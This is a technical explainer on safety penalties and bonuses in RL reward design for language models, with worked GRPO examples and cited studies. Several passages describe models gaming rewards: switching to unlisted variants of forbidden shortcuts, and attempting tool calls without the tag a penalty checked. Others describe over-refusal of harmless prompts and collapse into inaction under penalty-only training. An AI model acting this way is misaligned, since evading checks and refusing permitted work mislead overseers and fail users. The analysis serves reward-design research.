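# Safety penalties in reward design: which errors they reach and what else they change

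## How a reward with a safety term trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program or another model gives it a numerical score, and a training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this on language models after pretraining to improve their mathematics and code, make them more useful in conversation, and make them less likely to do harm. To reduce harm, designers often use a safety penalty. They write a list of forbidden actions and subtract points from any output that matches an entry. Some also add points to outputs that a checker judges safe.

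The effects of both devices are hard to predict from the formula, because the training algorithm discards the absolute values of the scores and keeps only the differences between them. A list may match only a small share of the model's errors. A bonus for safety may weaken the incentive to be correct, depending on which outputs earn it.

### Policies, rewards and gradients

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives output $y$ to prompt $x$. An output (also called a completion, response or rollout) is one text drawn from that distribution. For an agent, a model that acts in several steps by running commands or placing calls, the output is the whole sequence of steps. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single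 number for how desirable the output is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives these definitions at textbook length.

The aim is a high average reward over the outputs that the model itself produces. The obstacle is that the reward usually comes from something like a test suite or a pattern match, and nobody can differentiate a test suite. Policy gradient methods get round this. The average reward on one prompt is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, in which only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the derivative is

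$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

The training algorithm samples some outputs and finds, for each one, the change in parameters that would make it more likely. It then makes that change in proportion to the output's reward, so the checker only has to return a number.

Used this way, the formula gives noisy gradient estimates. If all rewards lie between 10 and 11, every sampled output gets a strong upward push, and the good ones get only a slightly stronger one. The standard remedy is to subtract from the reward a baseline $b$, a number that does not depend on the output. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that this leaves the average gradient unchanged. The baseline contributes $b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities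 sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger push for a larger advantage in either direction.

### GRPO: scoring each output against its siblings

Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second model to predict the reward, and that model is typically about as large as the one in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The trainer samples a group of $G$ outputs and scores them all. Call the average score $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which is the square root of the average squared distance from $\mu$.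 An output with score $r_i$ then has the advantage

$$A_i = (r_i - \mu)\,/\,\sigma$$

GRPO computes the advantage $A_i$ by subtracting the group's mean reward from the reward for output $i$ and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Every token of the output receives the same $A_i$, so the good lines in a long answer get the same push as a single bad line. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, but 8 or 16 is now the convention. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and its original form penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, but neither is part of the advantage calculation.

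Adding the same constant $c$ to every reward in the group raises the mean by $c$ too, so each difference $r_i - \mu$ stays the same, as do the spread $\sigma$ and the advantages. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the advantages unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow together. (This doesn't hold for Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by $\sigma$.) A reward of −2 therefore punishes an output only if the other outputs in the group did better. In a group of seven forbidden answers and one harmless failure, the harmless failure has the best score, and training makes it more likely. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an unsafe output can get a positive advantage if the rest of its group scored lower.

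If all the rewards in a group are equal, every $r_i$ equals $\mu$, every advantage is zero, and the rewards produce no update, whether all eight answers were perfect or all eight were terrible. *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ outputs agree with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $G = 8$, that is under 1% for a prompt the model gets right half the time, and about 66% for one it gets right one time in twenty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

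Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with GRPO on harmful prompts, using a reward that depended only on whether the response was safe. In half of the groups of eight responses, all eight were unsafe. These groups gave zero advantages, just as groups of eight safe responses do, so the safety reward often did nothing on the prompts where the model behaved worst. On the hard prompts, the unsafe responses also became more varied during training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for keeping its outputs diverse and still applies when the advantages are zero. The zero advantages occur regardless, but this explanation requires an entropy bonus, which some recipes omit (Mistral's Magistral is one, according to Wang and colleagues), and its proof assumes that every response the model can reach is unsafe.

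Adding a second term to the reward can make such a group produce an update, provided that the term differs between outputs. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of four attempts at a bug fix that all fail the hidden test. If the reward depends only on the test, the group produces no update. If some of the attempts also ran destructive commands and a rule subtracts reward for that, the scores differ and the group produces an update. This update teaches the model to avoid destructive commands, which is an improvement, but it doesn't teach the model to fix the bug.

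### The composite reward

Most rewards with a safety term are variations on one sum:

$$R(y) = C(y) + \beta\, S(y) - \lambda\, L(y)$$

$C$ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. $S$ is 1 if a checker judges the output safe, and $\beta$ is the size of the safe bonus. $L$ is 1 if the output matches an entry on the list of forbidden actions, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty.

Published rewards differ from this in several ways. Li and Shi apply the penalty only to the tokens of the offending action, and normalize it separately from the outcome reward before combining the two. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses five parts: a safety score worth up to 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on sensitive ones, a reward of 1.0 for complying with a sensitive prompt instead of refusing it, and penalties for hallucinated tool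 calls, retrieval faults and broken formatting. None of the five directly rewards a correct answer. For high-risk moments in emotional-support conversations, *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) rewards any action on a list of safe strategies and penalizes all others. This is feasible when the system picks from a fixed set of strategies. For free text or shell commands, nobody can list all the acceptable outputs, so designers list the forbidden ones instead.

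With a list of forbidden actions, outputs fall into four kinds:

| Kind of output | $C$ | $S$ | $L$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | $1 + \beta$ |
| Unlisted error: wrong, but matches no entry | 0 | 1 | 0 | $\beta$ |
| Fallback: a harmless way of not doing the task | 0 | 1 | 0 | $\beta$ |
| Listed unsafe output | 0 | 0 | 1 | $-\lambda$ |

The table applies when the safety checker passes everything the list does not catch, which is usually the case when the list is the checker. An output that gets the right result through a forbidden action counts as a listed unsafe output, with reward $1 - \lambda$. If the model should refuse a request, refusing counts as the correct answer, not a fallback.

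The two middle rows are identical, so a model receives the same total reward for a wrong answer as for abstaining, refusing or handing the task to a person.

A safety term tends to make a model fall back on inaction or refusal when little else in the reward discourages it. When Li and Shi trained with a penalty and no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid forbidden actions is to stop acting. Milder versions occur in ordinary safety training. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, plain GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's refusal rate on harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark from 0.4% to 25.6%, while its harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 52.3% to 18.8%. On Qwen3-8B, refusals rose only from 0.4% to 2%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

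### Safe and correct are different properties

One example is a prompt for a shell command to delete log files older than thirty days, on a machine where the designer has forbidden recursively deleting the whole disk or changing any access permissions.

- **Safe and correct:** the command deletes the old logs and touches nothing else.
- **Safe and wrong:** the command misspells the directory and deletes nothing.
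- **Unsafe and correct:** the command deletes the right files, but first gives every user write access to the disk.
- **Unsafe and wrong:** the command wipes the disk.

A command might also delete logs older than three days when it should delete only those older than thirty. This error destroys nearly four weeks of logs that somebody wanted to keep, but it matches no entry on the list and earns the same reward as the misspelling. An unlisted error is simply one the designer didn't write down, and it can still do serious damage.

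Experiments can change a model's safety while its correctness stays about the same. On TerminalBench, where an agent runs real commands in a container, Li and Shi compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on outcomes alone with one whose reward also penalized destructive commands. Violations averaged 3.71 per episode without the penalty and 0.66 with it. Task success was 12% without the penalty and 10% with it, a difference within the noise of five runs. Because the model rarely completed tasks under either reward, this is better evidence that safety can improve without correctness improving than that the penalty leaves task success unharmed.

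Some rewards assign a separate value to each combination of correctness and safety. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) has the model commit to a plan before it answers. The base reward is +2.0 for a correct plan with a safe answer, −0.5 for a wrong plan with a safe answer, −2.0 for a correct plan with an unsafe answer, and 0 for a wrong plan with an unsafe answer. When the plan is wrong, the base reward alone therefore favors an unsafe answer over a safe one. The full reward adds weighted safety terms, presumably to correct this.

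### Eight answers to one prompt

Suppose the model answers the log-file prompt eight times. Three answers are correct, four are unlisted errors, including the misspelled directory and the three-day command, and one is a listed unsafe output, the command that wipes the disk. None is a fallback.

Start with no safety term at all: reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The mean is $3/8 = 0.375$. Each correct answer lies 0.625 above it and each wrong answer 0.375 below, so

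$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.625^2 + 5 \times 0.375^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.2344} \approx 0.484$$

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{0.625}{0.484} \approx +1.29 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

Bay and Yearick give a shortcut for rewards of 0 and 1: with $k$ correct answers out of $G$, $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, here $\sqrt{15}/8$. They also prove that $\sigma$ is the factor by which GRPO scales the whole update for the prompt. Its maximum is 0.5, at an even split, so this group is close to as informative as a group of eight can be. (Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 under the root will print +1.21 and −0.72.)

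The advantages sum to zero, with $3 \times 1.29$ upward and $5 \times 0.77$ downward, or about 3.87 each way. Four fifths of the downward push falls on the unlisted errors. A plain correctness reward already discourages every mistake in the group, including those no designer thought to list. The reason to add a safety term is that the correctness reward discourages a misspelled directory exactly as strongly as a wiped disk.

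The safety term's effect on these two numbers depends on a series of choices, and their order matters. The first is coverage, the share of the model's wrong outputs that the penalty applies to, because no value of $\lambda$ makes up for a list that misses most of the errors. The second is whether to give a safe bonus at all, since $\beta$ changes the reward for an unlisted error. The third is the size of $\lambda$. If no pair of weights ranks the four kinds of output acceptably, the designer can replace the plain sum with a gate, which gives other reward only if the output is safe. A gate is only as good as the safety judgments it relies on, so the next decision is who or what may veto an output. Testing comes last, and it has to check both whether the model still does forbidden things and whether it has stopped getting the task right.

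## Measuring how many errors the penalty reaches

Coverage is the probability that the penalty fires, given that the output is wrong. In the notation of the composite reward,

$$\text{coverage} = P(L = 1 \mid C = 0)$$

The designer has to measure coverage, because it depends on the model, the prompts and the stage of training as well as on the list itself. A list with one forbidden command that the model keeps issuing can have much higher coverage than a list of forty that it rarely issues.

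### Sampling, labeling and counting

The procedure is short:

1. Take prompts from the training mix and sample several outputs for each from the starting model, with the same tools and sampling settings as in training.
2. Label every output correct or wrong.
3. Run the penalty code on every output and record where it fires.
4. Divide the number of wrong outputs on which it fired by the number of wrong outputs.

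Labeling the errors takes most of the work. The labels should come from people or from a grader that isn't used to compute the reward. If the test suite used to compute the reward doesn't catch the command that deletes three-day-old logs, labels from that suite will mark the command as correct, and the fraction will leave out that error.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far a training grader's scores can differ from those of other judges. The researchers used GRPO to train a small Gemini model to interview simulated psychiatric patients, with a larger Gemini model as the grader. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model scored 0.270 higher than its starting version when graded by the larger Gemini model and 0.165 higher when graded by a GPT model. Psychiatrists scored the trained model higher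 in 46 of 60 matched pairs of transcripts, and the Gemini grader did so in 55 of them.

The fraction's denominator contains only wrong outputs, so outputs that are correct but unsafe need to be counted separately. One example is the command that deletes the right files after opening the disk to every user.

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 outputs, of which 400 are correct, 60 are listed unsafe outputs and 540 are unlisted errors. Coverage is 60 of the 600 errors, or 10%. If the outputs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 7.6% to 12.4%. Outputs for the same prompt tend to contain similar mistakes, so the real uncertainty is larger, and an auditor should estimate it by resampling whole prompts instead of single outputs.

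A plain count treats a wiped disk and a misspelled directory as equals. To separate them, the designer can give each wrong output a weight $w(y)$ for its severity:

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{\text{wrong } y} w(y)\, L(y)}{\sum_{\text{wrong } y} w(y)}$$

Suppose all 60 listed outputs wipe the disk and get weight 100. Of the 540 unlisted errors, 90 destroy logs that somebody wanted and get weight 20, and the other 450 do nothing and get weight 1. Weighted coverage is then 73%, while plain coverage is 10%. If the designer decides that lost logs are half as bad as a lost disk and raises their weight to 50, weighted coverage falls to 55%. Because the weighted figure depends partly on the designer's opinions, a report should list the weights and give the plain figure too.

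Ordinary sampling gives little information about very rare harms. If none of 1,000 independent outputs wipes the disk, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. To test whether the list catches such an event, an auditor can write prompts that provoke it. The auditor should report the result as a separate figure, because these prompts change the mix of errors.

Training also changes the mix of errors, so the measurement should be repeated periodically. In the psychiatric-intake work, the grader found invented facts in 46.5% of the starting model's simulated interviews and in 3.1% after training. The share of interviews that skipped at least one critical question fell proportionally much less, from 96.9% to 60.6%. A list based on the starting model's errors would have suited the trained model poorly.

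Coverage also tends to fall when the penalty works. Once the model has stopped producing listed unsafe outputs, every remaining error is unlisted and coverage is zero. Low coverage late in training therefore doesn't mean that the list was badly chosen. The unlisted errors in the latest sample are the candidates for new entries.

### What ten percent coverage can achieve

The same model produces 40% correct outputs, 6% listed errors and 54% unlisted errors. If the penalty works perfectly, the listed errors disappear and their 6% of the probability moves to the remaining outputs. If it spreads in proportion to their current probabilities, each output's probability grows by a factor of $1/0.94$. Correct outputs rise to 42.6% and unlisted errors to 57.4%, so the total error rate falls from 60% to 57.4%.

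In general, with an error rate $e$ and coverage $c$, removing every listed error in this way leaves an error rate of

$$e' = \frac{e\,(1-c)}{1 - e\,c}$$

| Coverage | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 57.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 42.9% |
| 90% | 60% | 13.0% |

Proportional spreading is an assumption, but at 10% coverage the other possibilities don't lower the error rate much either. If all the freed probability went to correct answers, the error rate would be 54%, and if it all went to other errors, the rate would stay at 60%. No value of $\lambda$ moves the error rate outside this range unless the model generalizes from the listed errors to unlisted ones. If the 6% were wiped disks, removing them would be very useful, but the model would get the task right hardly more often than before.

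The correctness reward has to do the rest, and the penalty interferes with it. Take the eight answers to the log-file prompt, where every wrong answer had an advantage of −0.77 under correctness alone, and subtract 1 from the listed output. The rewards are now 1 for each of the three correct answers, 0 for each of the four unlisted errors and −1 for the listed output, so

$$\mu = \frac{3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 - 1}{8} = 0.25$$

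$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.75^2 + 4 \times 0.25^2 + 1.25^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.4375} \approx 0.661$$

$$A_{\text{correct}} \approx +1.13 \qquad A_{\text{unlisted}} = \frac{-0.25}{0.661} \approx -0.38 \qquad A_{\text{listed}} \approx -1.89$$

The penalty halves the push against each of the four unlisted errors, although those answers and their rewards haven't changed. It lowers the group's average reward from 0.375 to 0.25, which puts the unlisted errors closer to average. On its own, this would move their advantage to −0.52. The penalty also widens the spread of the rewards from 0.484 to 0.661, and because GRPO divides by the spread, this shrinks the advantage further, to −0.38. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread, so only the change in the average affects the push, which weakens by a third. The unlisted errors' share of the downward push falls from 80% to 44%.

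The effect is large in this group because one answer in eight is on the list. In a very large group with the 40/6/54 mix, the penalty changes the advantage of unlisted errors from −0.82 to −0.58. If each output has a 6% chance of matching the list, 61% of groups of eight contain no match, and the penalty leaves their advantages unchanged. The loss of pressure on unlisted errors occurs in the remaining groups and grows with $\lambda$.

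### Where the probability goes

A model's probabilities sum to 1, so any probability that leaves a forbidden output moves to other outputs. The softmax function, which turns the model's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities, shows how:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Lowering one option's score shrinks the denominator but doesn't change the other options' numerators. The other options' probabilities therefore all rise by the same factor, and their ratios to one another stay the same.

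*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this directly in a controller that chooses insulin doses and meals for people with diabetes. When a rule marks an action as unsafe, a filter called a shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from that action's score before the controller chooses. Subtracting 5 divides the action's odds by about 148. An action with a probability of 6% drops to 0.04%, and the probabilities of the other actions grow by a factor of 1.063, almost exactly the proportional spreading assumed above. The shield makes those other actions more likely but does not improve them.

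A reward penalty redistributes probability less proportionally, because it changes the scores through training. In a model with a separate score for every output, and a reward of −1 for listed outputs and 0 for all others, the policy gradient for score $z_i$ is $\pi_i (r_i - J)$, where $J$ is the average reward. If the listed outputs have a total probability of 6%, then $J = -0.06$, and the score of each unlisted output rises in proportion to $0.06\,\pi_i$. An output with a probability of 30% gets fifteen times the increase of one with a probability of 2%. Common outputs therefore gain more than their proportional share of probability, and if the model's most common output is an unlisted error, such as the misspelled directory, that error gains the most.

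Adding the correctness reward reverses the direction for wrong answers, as long as the penalty isn't too large. In real language models, outputs also share parameters, so training against one destructive command can make similar commands less likely or more likely, including some that match no entry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, named a more directed version of the problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". When a designer penalizes an action that a system favors, the system is likely to choose the most similar action that the penalty doesn't match, because whatever made the original action score well usually makes similar actions score well too. If the list forbids one command for changing access permissions, the system is likely to use another program that has the same effect.

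Forbidden shortcuts that complete the task are the entries most exposed to this under the composite reward. Such a shortcut earns $1 - \lambda$, while a variant that isn't on the list earns 1, plus the safe bonus if there is one, so training rewards switching to the variant. A forbidden action that also fails the task, such as the accidental disk wipe, creates no such incentive. Its unlisted variants earn the same as any other unlisted error, and the correctness reward discourages them all. Training can reward a variant only after the model happens to produce it, because GRPO scores only the model's own outputs.

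In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reject malicious requests. They first penalized only outputs that contained the tag marking a tool call, and found that the model could still attempt tool calls without writing the tag. The penalty missed these attempts because it checked for the tag and not for the harmful call itself. The researchers don't report how often this happened, so this is a clear example but not a measurement. They responded by training a classifier to recognize refusals, and then gave the reward only if the output contained no tool call and also clearly refused.

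### The theorem on omitted attributes

Designers may be unable to complete the list of forbidden commands, for the same reasons that contracts have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward designers to people who draft contracts, because both lose some of an intended goal when they turn it into something they can implement. Economists explain gaps in contracts in several ways: drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every contingency takes too much effort.

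Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad an incomplete objective can get. In their model, a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world and hands a robot an objective that mentions only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The human's utility rises with every attribute, and the robot's objective rises with every attribute it mentions.
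- Resources are limited, and having more of any attribute uses some of them up.
- Every attribute has a floor below which it can't go.
- The robot keeps improving its objective until it reaches the maximum, or forever if there is no maximum.

If the process settles, every attribute the objective omits ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, and score higher. So the process would not have settled.

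Whether that is a disaster depends on how low the floor is. The main theorem's condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, no attribute can go to infinity, up or down, while the others keep the human satisfied. Under this condition, for any incomplete objective and any chosen level of utility, full optimization drives utility to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary for this result.

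Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can't sum to more than 100. The recommender's objective counts only revenue and engagement, which are the easier ones to measure. To put numbers on it, give every attribute a floor of zero and start with low revenue and engagement:

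| Stage | Revenue, engagement (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Robot's objective | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective at first increases utility, which peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting point. The robot's score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the score would miss the decline.

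The theorem's assumptions fit a safety penalty only loosely, so it doesn't prove that short lists backfire. It assumes that the objective can always be increased further, but a penalty on listed actions is flat once the model stops taking them. It assumes competition for resources, but avoiding a disk wipe doesn't use up anything needed to spell the directory correctly. In GRPO, the closest thing to a shared resource is the downward push within a group, where the listed output took a larger share and left less for the unlisted errors. The theorem also assumes that nothing in the objective responds to the omitted attributes, but a correctness reward responds to every error its tests detect. Real training runs also stop, often well before the optimum.

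The theorem applies better to the rest of the reward. If a judge model rewards answers that look thorough, and neither the judge nor the list accounts for whether old logs survive, their survival is an omitted attribute in the full sense. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the human can do better by revising the objective as the world changes. For a safety penalty, that means measuring coverage again during training and adding to the list.

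### Lists from two medical projects

The psychiatric-intake training has one of the more elaborate published lists. The grader reads the whole interview and can raise eight flags, in two groups:

| Group | Flag | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Recommending a contraindicated treatment | 3.0 |
| Critical | Inventing facts | 2.0 |
| Critical | Revealing the treatment plan before the assessment is finished | 2.0 |
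| Critical | Settling on a diagnosis too early | 2.0 |
| Red-team | Missing a warning sign of acute harm | 2.0 |
| Red-team | Agreeing to an inappropriate or out-of-scope request | 2.0 |
| Red-team | Leaving out a critical question | 1.5 |
| Red-team | Underrating the urgency of the case | 1.5 |

The reward is three times a clinical quality score between 0 and 1, minus the largest penalty in each group, minus small deductions for technical errors and interviews that run too long. A single contraindicated treatment therefore cancels a perfect clinical score.

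Each of these entries is a category of failure, and a judge model decides whether an interview falls into it, so the entries cover far more errors than a pattern match on forbidden text would. Several entries describe omissions. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's text can block a bad prescription but can't catch a question the model never asked. The training grader can catch such omissions because every simulated patient comes with an answer key.

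However, taking only the largest penalty in each group reduces coverage. An interview that skips a critical question and also underrates the urgency loses 1.5, the same as one that only skips the question. The starting model skipped at least one critical question in 96.9% of the evaluation interviews. If the rate was similar in training and the skipped-question flag fired every time, the urgency flag almost never changed the reward. With this kind of reward, the auditor should count an error as covered only if removing it would raise the score.

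In 256 scenarios written to provoke unsafe behavior, the trained model underrated the urgency in 12.9%, down from 30.5%. Contraindicated treatments fell from 6.2% to 0.8%, and missed warning signs from 10.9% to 6.2%. It's hard to attribute these improvements to the penalties, because the clinical quality score also rewards good triage and safety planning, and there was no comparison run without the penalties. The automated evaluation leaves out two of the eight flags, early diagnosis and inappropriate requests, so it can't show whether those errors went down.

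No flag covers ordering the wrong medical tests. In the 60 consultations with psychiatrists playing the patients, the trained model and the starting model each ordered inappropriate tests in 16.7%, although the trained model more often recommended a full set of appropriate tests. The equal error rates would be expected if neither the penalty nor the rest of the reward affected this error, but 60 consultations is a small sample.

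The insulin shield from the diabetes testbed works with numbers instead of judgments, which makes its gaps easy to find. It has three rules, stated in milligrams of glucose per deciliter of blood:

- Below 60, the shield favors a rescue meal and penalizes every insulin dose above zero.
- From 70 to 180, it penalizes every dose above the two smallest.
- At any level, it predicts the patient's glucose over the coming period for the controller's most likely doses, combined with every possible meal, and penalizes combinations that would take glucose too low or too high.

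Between 60 and 70, neither fixed rule applies. A patient at 65 is already below the range that the shield's own rule treats as safe, and only the prediction protects them from a large insulin dose. This protection works only if the prediction is right, and it covers only the doses the controller currently rates most likely. If the shield penalizes all of those, some of their probability moves to doses it hasn't checked.

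The predictive rule is still the most useful of the three as a model for other lists. It checks for a consequence, dangerously low or high glucose, so it can catch combinations that nobody thought to list. A shell-command penalty could do the same by running the command in a disposable copy of the machine and checking which files have disappeared. This would catch the wiped disk however the model wiped it, and also the command that deletes three-day-old logs.

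### Penalizing everything that isn't approved

The opposite design lists what is allowed and penalizes the rest. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, the emotional-support project, does this for conversations with signs of suicide or self-harm. A small decision model chooses among ten counseling strategies, such as empathic validation, examining the evidence or crisis intervention. In a high-risk conversation, crisis intervention earns +4 and each of the other nine strategies earns −1. To keep the model from treating everyone as a suicide risk, choosing crisis intervention when there is no risk earns −2.

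The penalty covers every wrong strategy in high-risk conversations by construction, so the decision model can't avoid it by switching to a different wrong strategy. Full coverage still doesn't guarantee that the model stops making errors. It chose crisis intervention in only 80.7% of 938 high-risk test cases, so about 180 people in apparent danger got some other response. Some of these errors came from random exploration, which was still running.

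The penalty seems to matter. A language model trained on the decision model's choices failed to recognize 31% of high-risk cases. When the researchers removed the safety reward, it failed to recognize 64%, while its rated strategy effectiveness rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.71 out of 5.

With an approved set, the penalty also applies to good outputs that the designer left out. For example, someone in a high-risk conversation may already be with an emergency team and want only to be heard. Empathic validation might be the right response, but the reward penalizes it. A designer can think through most such cases when there are ten strategies and one kind of emergency, but an approved set of shell commands would leave out many good commands.

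The eight answers to the log-file prompt show the cost. Suppose the approved set contains two of the three correct commands and none of the wrong ones, and everything outside it loses 1. The advantages under each design are:

| Answer | Correctness only | Penalty on the listed output | Penalty on everything unapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved (2) | +1.29 | +1.13 | +1.60 |
| Correct but not approved (1) | +1.29 | +1.13 | +0.44 |
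| Unlisted error (4) | −0.77 | −0.38 | −0.73 |
| Listed unsafe output (1) | −0.77 | −1.89 | −0.73 |

The approved set restores nearly all the pressure against ordinary errors. It also cuts the encouragement for the unapproved correct answer by two thirds, so over many updates the model will drift toward the two commands the designer had in mind. And it penalizes wiping the disk no more than misspelling the directory, so it loses the distinction that justified a safety term. A designer who wants to discourage ordinary errors and also penalize the worst actions more heavily needs an approved set plus an extra penalty for those actions.

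If the approved set includes a fallback, such as handing the task over, the fallback earns 0. At a penalty of 1, the unapproved correct answer also earns 0, and at a higher penalty it earns less than the fallback.

The decision model must also recognize when an approved set applies. It chose crisis intervention in 3.05% of ordinary conversations. About 96% of its crisis interventions in the test went to people at high risk, but the reported figures imply that the test had roughly as many high-risk cases as ordinary ones. If only 1% of conversations were high-risk and the model chose crisis intervention at the same rate within each group, about four in five crisis interventions would go to people who weren't in crisis.

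### When a short list is enough

Low coverage is often deliberate, for good reasons. A short list targets the few actions that would do great harm even once, such as wiping a disk or prescribing a drug that could kill the patient. Checking for them is quick and takes little compute, which matters when a training run scores millions of outputs. A person can also read the whole list and dispute what is on it. The correctness reward is meant to handle ordinary mistakes, so a list with 10% coverage might do everything its designer wanted.

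Li and Shi's results for destructive shell commands offer limited support for this, since their penalty cut violations by more than four fifths. Long lists also have drawbacks. Each added entry is another chance to penalize an acceptable output, and a penalty that fires more often makes up more of the training signal.

The argument relies on a division of labor, and it holds when these conditions are met:

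- **The correctness reward detects the unlisted errors.** An auditor can check this with the coverage sample, by counting the wrong outputs that neither the list nor the tests pick up.
- **Severity-weighted coverage is high,** and stays high when somebody else chooses the weights.
- **The entries match effects, or the harm has few routes.** Otherwise the model can learn a variant that escapes the list, especially where the forbidden action helps to complete the task.
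- **The listed harm turns up in training.** If the model wipes the disk once in 10,000 outputs, fewer than one group of eight in a thousand will contain an example, and the penalty will hardly ever fire.

Rarity is a problem for the defense of short lists, because these lists are supposed to target rare, severe harms. Designers can work around this by adding prompts that provoke the harm. Such scenarios, drawn from a pool of 2,583, made up about 2% of the psychiatric-intake training mix.

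For the log-file task, whether the list of forbidden commands is sufficient depends on what the tests check. If they check that files newer than thirty days are still there, the three-day command fails and the correctness reward already discourages it, so a list that forbids only disk wipes and permission changes is probably enough. If they check only that the old files are gone, a command that empties the entire log directory passes the tests, matches no entry on the list and earns full reward.

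## Deciding whether to pay for safe outputs

In the simplest setup, a bonus for safe outputs and a penalty of the same size for unsafe ones train the model identically, even though the bonus looks riskier because it rewards mistakes such as the misspelled directory. The choice of which safe outputs to reward matters more than the choice between a bonus and a penalty.

### Equal bonuses and penalties

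When the list is the checker, an output counts as safe exactly when it matches no entry, so $S = 1 - L$. The composite reward then becomes

$$R = C + \beta(1-L) - \lambda L = C + \beta - (\beta+\lambda)\,L$$

Every output receives the standalone $\beta$, so subtracting the group's average removes it. What remains is a penalty of size $\beta+\lambda$. For the eight answers to the log-file prompt, the numbers are:

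| Answer | Reward with a bonus of 0.5 | Reward with a penalty of 0.5 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (3) | 1.5 | 1 | +1.24 |
| Unlisted error (4) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Listed unsafe output (1) | 0 | −0.5 | −1.46 |

The average reward is 0.81 with the bonus and 0.31 with the penalty, but each answer is the same distance from the average under both designs, so the spread is 0.556 either way. Both designs weaken the push against an unlisted error from −0.77 to −0.56. If a reward has both a bonus and a penalty, an auditor should therefore add their weights. A bonus of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5 are together equivalent to the earlier penalty of 1, which cut that push to −0.38.

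A bonus has a different effect when it goes to only some of the safe outputs. Suppose the model hands the task to a person instead of making one of the four unlisted errors, and the designer gives a bonus of 0.5 for the handover and none for other safe outputs. If listed errors carry no penalty, the handover gets an advantage of +0.13 and every wrong answer gets −0.94. If the reward depended only on correctness, the handover and the wrong answers would all get −0.77. The bonus therefore makes the handover slightly more likely and strengthens the push against errors.

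Rewarding safe steps can also encourage longer episodes. If an agent earns 0.1 for every step without a forbidden action and 1.0 for success, a failed run of twenty safe steps earns 2.0, while a successful run of five earns 1.5. The agent therefore has an incentive to prolong the episode rather than finish the task. A penalty of 0.1 for each forbidden step creates no such incentive, because neither run contains a forbidden step.

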